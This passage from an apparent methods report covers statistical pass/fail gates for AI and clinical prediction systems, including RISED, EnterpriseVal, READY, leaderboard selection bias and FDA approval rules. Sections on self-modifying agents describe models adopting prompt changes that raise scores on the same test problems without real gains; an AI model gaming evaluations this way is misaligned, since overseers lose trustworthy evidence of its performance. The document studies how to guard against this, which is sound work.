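Each verdict should lead to a different action. After a pass, the organisation can approve the system, with monitoring, for the uses and populations it tested. After a fail, it needs to find the cause, because grading more items will probably confirm the problem. After an inconclusive verdict, it should grade more items on the dimensions that caused it, in a follow-up planned in advance. Inconclusive verdicts will be common on small tests, since a system with a true score of 0.85 gets one about 65% of the time on a single dimension with 100 items. The policy should state that a system with an inconclusive verdict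 stays out of use until the new evidence arrives, or people can end up treating the verdict as an informal pass.

The fail verdict does need a correction, because one failed dimension is enough to trigger it. Suppose a gate has eight independent criteria, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly failing a system exactly at the limit. A system at the limit on all eight then has an 18% chance of at least one wrong fail. Correcting for this changes some fails to inconclusive. It doesn't change which systems pass, so it affects only what the organisation does next.

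### RISED: a gate for clinical prediction

*RISED* is the fullest published example of a three-way gate. Its name stands for five dimensions: Reliability, Inclusivity, Sensitivity, Equity and Deployability. Four of them decide the verdict, with two criteria each:

| Dimension | Main criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Encoding the same patient data differently changes fewer than 5% of decisions | Patients stay in nearly the same risk order |
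| Inclusivity | AUC differs by at most 0.05 between the best and worst subgroups | Predicted risks are off by at most 10 points on average in each subgroup |
| Sensitivity | Moving the decision cutoff anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90 changes at most 10% of decisions | At most 15% of patients are within five points of the cutoff |
| Deployability | Scoring the whole test set takes at most 500 milliseconds | For at least 80% of patients, the feature that matters most is among the model's top three |

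The fifth dimension, Equity, measures whether risk scores follow patients' real needs. The result depends on how the evaluator measures need. In a set of hospital diabetes records, the correlation between risk scores and need was 0.149 with the recorded outcome as the measure of need and 0.762 with the number of earlier hospital stays. The threshold of 0.70 lies between these values, so the framework reports Equity as a diagnostic that cannot block a system.

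The verdict on each criterion follows the three-way rule, with a 95% BCa interval. Bellibatlu and his co-authors trained a model on each of seven datasets and tested it on a held-out fifth:

| Dataset | All records | Test records | AUC | Reliability: decisions changed | Inclusivity: AUC gap | Sensitivity: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
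| Heart disease, 1989 | 303 | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Hospital diabetes records | 99,492 | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| NHIS 2024 survey, heart disease | 9,747 | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| NHIS 2023 survey, diabetes | 27,114 | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023 survey, diabetes | 4,096 | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
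| BRFSS 2024 survey, heart disease | 44,888 | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

Every model passed Deployability, but none passed the gate. The model for synthetic patients failed on two dimensions despite an AUC of 0.96. With only 61 test patients in the heart disease data, the software could not compute a stable BCa interval for the subgroup gap, so it sensibly recorded the result as inconclusive instead of using the point estimate.

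Bellibatlu and his co-authors say an informative verdict needs at least about 1,500 test cases, enough to detect a one-point difference from a 5% rate with 80% power. The usual formula gives about 3,700 (7.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01²). Averaging over several kinds of re-encoding may reduce that number, but 1,500 looks optimistic.

The Sensitivity criterion also failed on all three credit and income datasets, so it has failed nine times in ten attempts, with one inconclusive result. It tests an extreme range of cutoffs. For the synthetic patients, moving the cutoff by five points changed at most 2% of decisions, and the 19.9% came from moving it from 0.50 to 0.10. A bad threshold on one dimension does more harm when a system must pass every dimension than when scores are averaged, because it can block every system. The framework's documentation describes its thresholds as starting values that users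 should recalibrate.

### Does the correction in RISED work?

*RISED* rightly applies Holm's method to limit wrong fails across its eight criteria. Passes need no correction because a system must pass all eight. Counting subgroups separately raised the number of tests from eight to 21 but did not change the main verdicts on the synthetic data.

The published p-values are harder to follow. All eight null hypotheses state that the model misses the standard, so a small p-value should count in its favour. Three criteria with p-values below 0.001 pass, but two others with equally small values fail. The p-value for the share of patients near the cutoff is 0.43, although the measured share was 3.6% against a limit of 15%. With 2,000 patients, that difference should give a p-value close to 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the test. The verdicts mostly follow from the intervals, so the confusion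 does little harm here, but an organisation that copies the method should state two null hypotheses for each criterion. Rejecting the first, that the system misses the standard, gives a pass and needs no correction for multiple testing. Rejecting the second, that the system meets the standard, gives a fail and needs Holm's correction.

### The gap between the best and worst subgroups

Subgroup gates protect people whose poor results an overall score can hide. The Inclusivity criterion in *RISED* subtracts the lowest subgroup AUC from the highest, and this gap is biased upward. If ten subgroups of 100 items each all have a true accuracy of 0.87, each measured score has a standard error of 0.034, and the best score exceeds the worst by about 3.1 standard errors on average. The expected gap is therefore about 0.10, even though the system is equally accurate for all ten groups. Each subgroup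 would need about 430 items to bring the expected gap down to 0.05. Bootstrap resampling adds more noise, so the gaps in the resamples tend to be larger still.

Pooling attributes adds to the problem. The framework's definition compares subgroups within one attribute, such as race. But the gap of 0.059 for the synthetic patients is between people aged 75 and over and people recorded as "other" race, and some patients belong to both groups. A separate fairness tool measured a gap of 0.031 between racial groups for the same model, which is within the limit. AUC also tends to be lower among patients of similar age because age cannot help the model separate them, so some of the gap between age groups may reflect the patients rather than the model.

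A system that scores 0.70 for every group has no gap, and developers can close a gap by making the best-served group worse off. If the concern is whether the system is good enough for each group, the organisation should set a floor and require every subgroup's lower bound to reach it. This is another all-must-pass rule, so it needs no correction, but it again requires a large sample. With a floor of 0.80, a system with a true score of 0.87 in each of ten subgroups needs about 360 items per subgroup, or 3,600 in all, for an 80% chance of passing. A limit on the gap is still useful where unequal treatment is itself the harm, but the measure has to match that harm. On one of the income datasets, the AUC gap was a borderline 0.053, while one group received favourable predictions at only 43% of the rate of another.

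### Subgroups with fewer than 30 patients

In *RISED*, subgroups of fewer than 30 patients are reported but do not count towards the verdict. The headline gap of 0.328 for the NHIS 2024 survey breaks this rule by including two groups with about 14 and 26 test patients. These groups also help widen its interval, which runs from 0.248 to 0.718. Without them the gap is 0.221, and the model still fails.

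A subgroup size of 30 is a poor guide to how much evidence the subgroup provides. For accuracy against a threshold of 0.80, a group of 22 can pass an exact 95% lower bound with one error. For AUC, 30 people are far too few when the condition is rare. In the NHIS 2024 data, 7.5% of people had heart disease, so a group of 30 contains about two cases, and the AUC depends on how the model ranks those two people against the rest. A minimum number of positive and negative cases would be a better rule.

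Leaving out small groups also lets a system pass with no evidence about them. Under the three-way logic, such a group would be marked as inconclusive. The organisation can then collect more cases from it or limit the approval to the groups it has tested properly.

Approvals limited to particular groups are separate decisions. In an example from Niehaus and colleagues, proof that a drug works for men is neither a reason to approve it for women nor a requirement for doing so. If an organisation approves a system group by group, each decision has its own 5% error rate, but the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of groups. An organisation that promises to protect every group therefore needs a correction such as Holm's.

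The 99,492 records in the hospital diabetes dataset are hospital visits, and some patients appear more than once. Bellibatlu and his co-authors acknowledge that the bootstrap, by resampling visits, overstates how much evidence the data contain.

### EnterpriseVal: two thresholds in a global bank

Ali and colleagues' gate compares each metric's conservative bound with that metric's minimum and target, then returns one of three verdicts. If every bound reaches its target, the verdict is SCALE, and the bank can expand the use of the system without extra controls. If any bound misses its minimum, the verdict is REJECT. If every bound meets its minimum but at least one misses its target, the verdict is CONDITIONAL, and the bank can use the system with closer review, sampling or a narrower scope, along with a dated commitment to reach the target.

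Both favourable verdicts require every metric to pass, so neither needs a correction for multiple comparisons. A system below the minimum on any metric has at most an alpha chance of avoiding REJECT, and a system below any target has at most an alpha chance of getting SCALE. Unlike the RISED gate, this gate also returns REJECT when there is too little evidence, and only the under-sampled flag distinguishes those cases from rejections for poor performance.

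The pilot graded credit memos that two AI models had drafted. The figures are percentages:

| Metric | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | over 65 | over 70 | 88 | 76 |
| Key points captured | over 50 | over 55 | 99 | 96 |
| Irrelevant sentences | under 50 | under 55 (recorded in error) | 23 | 28 |
| Unsupported statements | under 10 | under 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
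| Guidance precision | over 75 | over 80 | 98 | 93 |
| Guidance recall | over 75 | over 80 | 80 | 95 |

On these raw scores, Llama 4 got SCALE on everything, and Gemini 2.5 got CONDITIONAL because of its recall. With 95% Wilson intervals, the verdicts on recall would have depended on the number of items graded, which the pilot did not record:

| Items graded | Gemini 2.5, recall 80% | Llama 4, recall 95% |
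|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92%, REJECT, under-sampled | 76% to 99%, CONDITIONAL |
| 100 | 71% to 87%, REJECT, under-sampled | 89% to 98%, SCALE |
| 300 | 75.1% to 84%, CONDITIONAL | 92% to 97%, SCALE |

At 80% recall, Gemini 2.5 needs about 290 items to get even the CONDITIONAL verdict it received. Ali and colleagues recommend grading more items, but that cannot raise the verdict to SCALE unless recall also rises, because a lower bound is never above the score.

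Llama 4's clean result is also uncertain. If the graders checked 100 citations and accepted 76, the interval runs from 67% to 83%. Its lower end is below the 70% target, so the verdict is CONDITIONAL. Reaching SCALE at that score requires about 225 citations, and more if citations from the same memo tend to be right or wrong together.

The pilot also did not meet the framework's own grading rules. A metric should count in the gate only if the graders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is at least 0.6, but the bank recorded no agreement figures, and the graders did not always work blind. Ali and colleagues present the verdicts as an illustration of the rule and plan to reissue them with sample sizes and intervals. They also expect that a bank would later reverse fewer approvals under an all-must-pass gate than under any weighted average of the same metrics, and they propose to test this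 by applying both rules to past decisions.

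## Choosing among candidates, retuning and retesting

A 95% lower bound limits false passes to 5% for one system that is chosen before the test and tested once. But a team usually builds several versions, studies their errors, changes a prompt and tests again. Each of these steps can raise the false-pass rate, even when the arithmetic behind the bound is correct.

### Reporting the best of several candidates

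Suppose a team builds ten versions of a system, each with a true score of 0.80, tests them all on 100 items and submits the best. Each version has a 4.7% chance of getting 87 or more right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is 38%, and the best score averages about 0.86. The usual lower bound is computed from the best version's results alone, so it doesn't account for that version having been selected from ten.

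Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures it on public leaderboards. The method draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks all the models again, and records how far the new leader's score on those tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled down to the full number of tasks, estimates the inflation. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples at full size, breaks down when models are nearly tied. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than this correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. When Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other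 half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

An outside gatekeeper often sees only the winning candidate, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden attempts a result could withstand. In the running example, 87 right answers are no longer enough if the vendor made even two independent attempts, while 90 would be enough for up to eight attempts and 92 for up to 59.

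Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so testing several of them inflates the best score less than the same number of independent attempts would. Yang and Chen's reference case is the 27 variants of Llama 4 that Meta tested privately before one release. Depending on how alike the variants are, they inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would. An outsider cannot observe that similarity, and its value depends on how it is defined. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation between scores was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled items and 0.92 when they resampled the subjects of one large benchmark. A gatekeeper with any leverage does better to ask the vendor for a log of every version tested.

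### Tuning on the test items

Suppose a system with a true score of 0.78 gets 79 of 100 items right. The team reads the 21 errors and adds instructions that fix nine of them but don't help with any other cases. The system now gets 88 items right and the exact lower bound rises to 0.81, so it passes, although its true score is still 0.78.

Tuning can also be less deliberate than this. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep any change that raises their score on the same 40 problems. In runs where no real improvement was available, the models still adopted 13 to 21 changes each. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help or did harm, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Noise in the 120-problem sample cannot by itself explain an error rate that high.

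*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance to expect on new data after the whole process of tuning and deployment. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of tuned prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items. It uses one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them. A bootstrap over items then gives confidence bands that hold for several tuning budgets at once.

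SIREN is better suited to comparing tuning methods than to gating a system. Its default weighting barely favours the better prompt, so two prompts that score 0.90 and 0.80 get weights of about 52% and 48%. The result is close to an average over the shortlist, but a gate has to test the one system that will go live.

### Retesting until a pass

If a system at the threshold has a 5% chance of falsely passing each test and retests on fresh items after every failure, its chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance rises to 40% with ten attempts and 64% with 20. Retesting raises the chance by less for systems well below the threshold. A system with a true score of 0.78 has a 1.6% chance of passing each 100-item test, and about an 8% chance of passing within five attempts.

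Adding items to a test until the bound clears the threshold has a similar effect. A team might check a 95% bound at 100 items and, if the system fails, add another 100 and check again. A system whose true performance equals the threshold then has about an 8% chance of passing. If the team can keep adding items and checking forever, that system is certain to pass eventually.

### Separate sets and a frozen system

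The standard protection against tuning is to keep the items that shape the system apart from the items that judge it:

1. Split the items at random into a development set and a qualification set. If items share a source, keep each source on one side.
2. Use only the development set to write prompts, choose among candidates and set cutoffs.
3. Freeze the system, and write down the threshold, the confidence level and the method for the bound.
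4. Score the frozen system on the qualification set and compute the bound once.
5. If the system fails, use new items to judge any changed version.

The last step is the easiest to break, because the errors in a failed qualification test are useful for improving the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for three sets: one for building, one for comparing designs, and an audit set that stays hidden until the candidate is frozen. An access log records which candidate was tested on which audit items and whether any result reached the process that generates candidates. If one did, those items are no longer fresh for the next version.

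Freezing also requires a rule about which changes matter. Chatrath and colleagues classify changes by the evidence they invalidate. If only the target or an assumption about human reviewers changes, the evaluator can recompute the result from saved runs. If the grading rule changes, the evaluator can regrade those runs if they contain everything the new rule needs. A change to the model, its tools or the population of cases requires new runs and a new qualification.

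### A fixed number of attempts

An organisation that wants to allow retests can set the total number of attempts in advance and divide alpha among them. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to attempts instead of dimensions. For example, five attempts at 1% each keep the total false-pass rate at or below 5%. The team can change the system between attempts as long as each attempt uses fresh items.

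On 100 items, tightening the level from 5% to 1% raises the cutoff from 87 right answers to 90. A system with a true score of 0.87 then passes any one attempt only 23% of the time and at least one of five attempts 74% of the time. A single test at the 5% level using all 500 items would pass it more than 99% of the time. Retesting makes sense when the system really changes between tests, but it uses a fixed number of items inefficiently.

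Some organisations cannot say how many attempts they will need. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, written at JPMorgan Chase, gives a schedule for an unlimited series. The kth test gets

α_k = α / (Z k ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39,

which adds up to exactly α over all k. For α = 5%, the first five tests get 3.1%, 0.6%, 0.26%, 0.14% and 0.09%. On 100 items, they require 88, 90, 91, 92 and 92 right answers. The constant matters, since Sengupta shows that a similar schedule with 2 in place of Z would spend about 1.7 times the permitted total.

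### One bound for every candidate

If the team sends only the best development candidate to qualification, its bound needs no correction for selection, but with a small development set the team may pick the wrong candidate. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, instead evaluate several candidates on the same qualification set and compute lower bounds that hold for all of them at once, so the winner's bound is valid however the team picks it.

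The first part of their bootstrap, called tilting, corrects a weakness of the percentile method, whose resamples centre on the observed score. Tilting gives wrong answers more weight until only 5% of resamples would score at least as high as the observed score, and the bound is the score at that weighting. For a single system with items marked right or wrong, this reproduces the exact bound, which is about 0.801 for 87 correct out of 100.

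The second part adjusts for the number of candidates. In each resample, the method scores every candidate on the same items, converts each score to its rank among that candidate's own resampled scores, and records the highest rank. The distribution of these maxima shows how high the top rank tends to be by chance, and the method lowers the 5% level accordingly. For five candidates, the level is near 1% if their errors are unrelated and near 5% if the candidates nearly always agree. Dividing the 5% level by five would give 1% in both cases.

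If a candidate gets every item right, there are no wrong answers to reweight, so Rink and Brannath suggest using the exact bound instead. In their simulations, the bounds reached their stated coverage, and on small samples the approach chose better models than sending only one candidate forward. The candidates were conventional statistical classifiers on simulated data, so it is unknown how large the gain would be for language-model systems. The guarantee also assumes that the candidates are fixed before anyone opens the qualification set, so any candidate the team builds after seeing the results counts as a new attempt.

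### Bounds that stay valid however often one looks

The betting method used for partial-credit scores on small tests also works when testers keep adding items until a system passes. With the same bets as before, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 1.125 after each right answer and halved after each wrong one. The system passes if the money reaches 20 units. If the system's true accuracy is 0.80 or lower, the money does not grow on average.

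Ville's inequality states that a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. This limit covers the whole sequence of bets, whereas an ordinary 95% bound limits the error only at one planned sample size. The evaluator can therefore check after every item, stop as soon as the system passes, or keep grading for another month. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process, and a test built on it anytime-valid.

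A system that gets every answer right passes after 26 items. One with a true score of 0.95 needs about 40 on average, and one at 0.87 needs about 250. A fixed test of 180 items gives the system at 0.87 an 80% chance of passing. The system with 87 right out of 100, which narrowly passes a one-off exact test, has not yet reached 20 units, so its test continues.

The bets have to be the right size for the system. With these bets, the gambler's money tends to shrink slowly over a long run of items from a system with 0.85 accuracy, so the system has about a one-in-four chance of never passing. Halving the bets, so that a right answer multiplies the money by 1.0625 and a wrong one by 0.75, makes the system certain to pass eventually, after about 360 items on average.

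### Using such bounds to admit system changes

Retesting is especially a problem for systems that modify themselves, because they may propose hundreds of changes without anyone counting them. ZayxShawn addresses this with a betting test of each change. The current and changed versions answer the same problems, and the test ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the change is no improvement, the changed version wins each remaining problem with probability at most one half. The test starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 1.5 when the changed version wins, and halves it when the changed version loses. The change is adopted if the money reaches 20 units, for which eight straight wins are enough.

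In runs where one large improvement was available, the betting rule adopted only that improvement. Keeping any change that raised the score led to three or more adopted changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. When the available gain was smaller, the betting rule still adopted no false changes but kept slightly less of the gain (14 points against 18).

The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a run with twenty independent worthless proposals could have up to a 64% chance of adopting at least one. The test also draws its problems from the same small set in every round, so later proposals can benefit from what earlier rounds revealed. ZayxShawn treats that effect as an empirical matter outside the theorem. The experiments used five random seeds and models of at most three billion parameters, so they are better evidence that the rule works in simple cases than that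 it is safe in general.

Sengupta's design limits the error over the whole series by giving each change a share of alpha from the schedule above. It compares the old and new versions on the same tasks, computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain, subtracts an allowance for how far the change shifts the distribution of results, and accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss. Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so the improvements reported there are not evidence that the gate works. Sengupta leaves open whether the error limit holds when the agent proposes its own changes.

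Tolerated losses can also accumulate. If each change may lower the score by one point, ten admitted changes may lower it by ten. Lonkar avoids this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version, rather than the latest one, on abilities that must not deteriorate, and by requiring an explicit test whenever the reference changes. The design tests each candidate on fresh items and uses a separate sample to check the automatic grader against a trusted procedure, because a change may alter the system's style in ways that mislead the grader. The guarantees rely on Hoeffding's inequality and so require many items. Comparing two versions with a five-point margin takes about 2,400 fresh items, before any allowance for grader error or multiple candidates. Lonkar tested the design only in a simulation, not on a real agent.

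### READY: a clinical audit with human review

The September 2026 paper on READY, by Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, applies the split between development and qualification to a realistic workflow. In each of 750 cases, an AI agent receives a patient's record and an audit question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finds the evidence, applies the clinical standard, answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. Sixteen agents worked through all the cases.

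If the agent's confidence reaches a cutoff, the organisation accepts the answer. Otherwise a person reviews the case. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of accepted cases, a is the agent's accuracy on them and h is the reviewers' success rate. Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the development half, they chose for each agent the cutoff that sent the fewest cases to review while keeping R at 0.81 or more, five points above the target of 0.76. They then froze the cutoff and required a 95% lower bound on R, computed on the other half, to reach 0.76. These are the results for seven of the 16 agents:

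| Agent | Accuracy alone (development half) | Sent to review | Reliability (qualification half) | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 0.843 | 0.811 | 66% |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 0.839 | 0.807 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | cannot pass |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 68% |
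| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 0.796 | 0.764 | 89% |

Fifteen of the 16 passed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a person. The qualification half matters because it can catch a system like GLM-5.2, whose reliability of 0.762 would pass a raw score rule but whose lower bound fails. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 would have qualified with 32.0% of cases reviewed. That calculation used the qualification half, so acting on it would require new cases.

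GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.681, against 0.601). The selection rule produced larger review shares than necessary. A looser cutoff, which the researchers had chosen for a target of 0.71, sent only 12.0% of Sonnet 5's cases to review and had a held-out bound of 0.783, above 0.76. But switching to that cutoff now would mean choosing it based on the held-out results, which the split is meant to prevent.

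Over a range of targets, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with the five-point margin on the development half, and only 46% qualified without it. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to selection bias, since a cutoff chosen because it just reaches the target on one half tends to do worse on the other. Low power must also contribute, because a policy whose true reliability equals the target passes a valid gate at most 5% of the time, even without selection bias.

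The 5% limit applies to each agent separately, as the paper acknowledges. If all 16 agents were exactly at the target and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 56%. An organisation that picks its agent from all 16 should divide alpha by 16. By the normal approximation, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would still pass, but GPT-5.6 Luna would not.

### Two versions of the READY bound

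The paper's method section and its appendix describe different bounds. The method section scores each qualification case 1 if the agent's answer is accepted and right, 0 if it is accepted and wrong, and 0.9 if the case goes to review. It then specifies a lower bound on the average of all 375 scores, computed by any valid method for scores between 0 and 1. This bound accounts for chance in both the agent's accuracy on accepted cases and the share of cases that go to review.

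The published figures come from the appendix, which applies the exact binomial bound only to the accepted cases and treats the review share as fixed. For Sonnet 5, 221 of the 264 accepted answers were right, which gives an exact bound of about 0.795. The overall bound is then 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 0.826.

Treating the review share as fixed makes little difference here. It leaves out less than 1% of the variance for Sonnet 5 and about 3% for GPT-5.4, because accepted and reviewed cases have fairly similar success rates. It would matter more if reviewers were far better than the agent. The method for bounding the average matters more. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound that fits the description in the method section, has a margin of 0.063 with 375 cases. Under it, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 would fail, and GPT-5.4 would pass with a bound of 0.764. A protocol that requires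 only "a valid procedure" therefore leaves some verdicts undetermined.

### The assumed success of human reviewers

No one reviewed the cases that the policies sent to people, so the reviewers' accuracy, h, is an assumption. It is set to 0.90 in the main analysis, and neither version of the bound includes any uncertainty about it. For GPT-5.4, the assumption accounts for 0.353 of the published bound of 0.797. It also means that no policy in the study can be more than 90% reliable, since every agent's accuracy on its accepted cases stayed below 0.90. GLM-5.2 sends so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers would raise its bound only to 0.736.

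Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values of h. Both agents passed every time, but the amount of review changed greatly:

| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4, sent to review | Sonnet 5, sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review in every case, but its advantage ranges from under two points to 27. The headline gap of about ten points comes from the 90% assumption.

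A constant 90% reviewer accuracy is also doubtful. Reviewers receive the cases on which the agent is least confident, which are probably harder than average, and a stricter cutoff changes which cases they receive. They may also defer to the agent's answer. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

This can be fixed by having reviewers handle a sample of the escalated cases and replacing h with a lower bound on their success rate. Because either of the two estimated bounds can now be wrong, each should get half of alpha. If reviewers resolved 90 of 100 cases correctly, the 97.5% exact lower bound on their success rate would be 0.82. Sonnet 5 would still qualify comfortably, GPT-5.4 would be almost exactly at 0.76, and GPT-5.6 Luna would fail.

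## Lower bounds and point estimates in regulation

An organisation that designs its own gate chooses the threshold, the confidence level and the method. In some regulated decisions, a government agency makes one or more of these choices. Medical regulators often base approval on a confidence bound, while US hiring guidelines start from a point estimate. The main texts on bank models and on AI in the European Union set no numerical requirement.

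### Non-inferiority margins

The maker of a new drug often wants to show only that the drug is about as good as an existing one. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, and the lack of a statistically significant difference is poor evidence that they are, since a tiny trial would find no significant difference between almost any two drugs. Regulators therefore use a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit they will accept. The trial succeeds if the lower confidence bound on the new drug's benefit minus the old drug's is greater than the negative of the margin.

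Suppose the existing drug cures 70% of patients and a placebo cures 50%. The non-inferiority margin has to be smaller than 20 points, or a drug no better than a placebo could pass. In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials, the FDA calls the existing drug's whole effect M1 and the largest acceptable loss of that effect M2. M2 is a matter of clinical judgement and is usually a fraction of M1. The usual test uses a one-sided 97.5% confidence bound.

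The same logic applies to an AI system that would replace a working process. Suppose loan officers decide 90 of 100 files correctly, the system 87 of another 100, and the organisation will accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points in accuracy. The difference is −3 points with a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 97.5% lower bound is −11.8 points and the system fails. With the same accuracy rates on 200 files each, the bound is −9.2 points and the system passes.

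The FDA requires the maker of a generic drug to measure how much of the drug reaches the blood from the generic and from the brand-name product. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. Equivalently, the one-sided 95% lower bound must be above 80% and the one-sided 95% upper bound must be below 125%.

### An estimate of 50% and a lower bound of 30%

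The FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) combined a point-estimate rule with a lower-bound rule. The FDA asked for an estimated vaccine efficacy of at least 50% and a lower confidence bound above 30%. Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease compared with a placebo.

Which condition decides depends on the size of the trial. If the vaccine and placebo groups are equally large, an exact binomial calculation with a 97.5% bound gives these figures:

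| COVID-19 cases in the trial | Lowest estimate that clears the 30% bound | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | the bound |
| 100 | 55% | the bound |
| 160 | 50% | both |
| 400 | 44% | the estimate |

The lower bound guards against lucky results in small trials. It is easy to clear in large trials, where the required point estimate keeps out vaccines that work but not well enough. For example, the final analysis of CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 gave an efficacy of 48%, with an interval from 31% to 61%, so the vaccine would have cleared the FDA's lower bound but missed the required point estimate.

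Like any rule based on a raw score, the requirement that the point estimate reach 50% fails a vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50% about half the time. The requirement on the lower bound protects against false passes only for vaccines with a true efficacy of 30% or less.

An AI gate of the same form might require a score of at least 0.80 and a 97.5% lower bound above 0.70. With the exact bound, a system needs 19 right answers out of 20, 80 out of 100 or 800 out of 1,000. The running example passes easily with 87. But a system with a true score of 0.75 passes the 100-item test 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the lower bound has to reach 0.80. An organisation that adopts the combined rule should therefore expect protection against true scores of 0.70 or lower, and treat 0.80 as a target that a passing system may not meet.

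The FDA did not name a confidence level. It asked for an "appropriately alpha-adjusted" interval, meaning one adjusted for interim analyses and multiple outcomes, and it applied the same 30% criterion to interim analyses. For a secondary outcome, it was willing to accept a lower bound between 0% and 30% if the trial had already succeeded on its primary outcome.

The agency also set a non-inferiority rule for later vaccines tested against a proven one. The lower bound on relative efficacy had to be above −10%, which allows up to 10% more cases than with the older vaccine. FDA slides describe a risk of such rules called bio-creep, where each new vaccine is slightly worse than the last but still passes. If every vaccine were exactly at the margin and became the comparator for the next, efficacy would fall from 50% to 27% in four steps. A vaccine exactly at the margin would rarely pass, but vaccines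 with smaller losses often would in large trials. Tolerated losses accumulate in the same way in self-modifying AI systems. Comparing each new vaccine or AI version with the same fixed reference prevents this.

The FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) drops both numbers. The agency now asks only that the estimate and the lower bound be "appropriately justified", so the developer must propose and defend both. Both editions are guidance, which the FDA does not treat as legally binding.

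### Which value the retinopathy trial had to beat

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects it from photographs without a doctor reading the images. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices and could fully analyse 819. Specialist graders found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and the system detected 173 of those. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it flags, was 87.2% after a statistical adjustment (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease that it clears, was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

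The abstract compares the sensitivity with a "superiority endpoint" of 85%. The estimate is above 85%, but the lower end of the interval is not, so the trial failed if the endpoint applied to the lower bound.

The methods section gives the null hypothesis as a sensitivity below 75% and the alternative as 85%, the value the researchers assumed when planning the trial. For specificity, the corresponding values were 77.5% and 82.5%. Each test was one-sided at the 2.5% level, and the trial succeeded only if it rejected both null hypotheses. The lower bound on sensitivity therefore had to exceed 75%, and it was 81.8%.

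The planned sample size confirms this reading. The formula for power, with a threshold of 0.75, a true score of 0.85, an alpha of 2.5% and 85% power, gives

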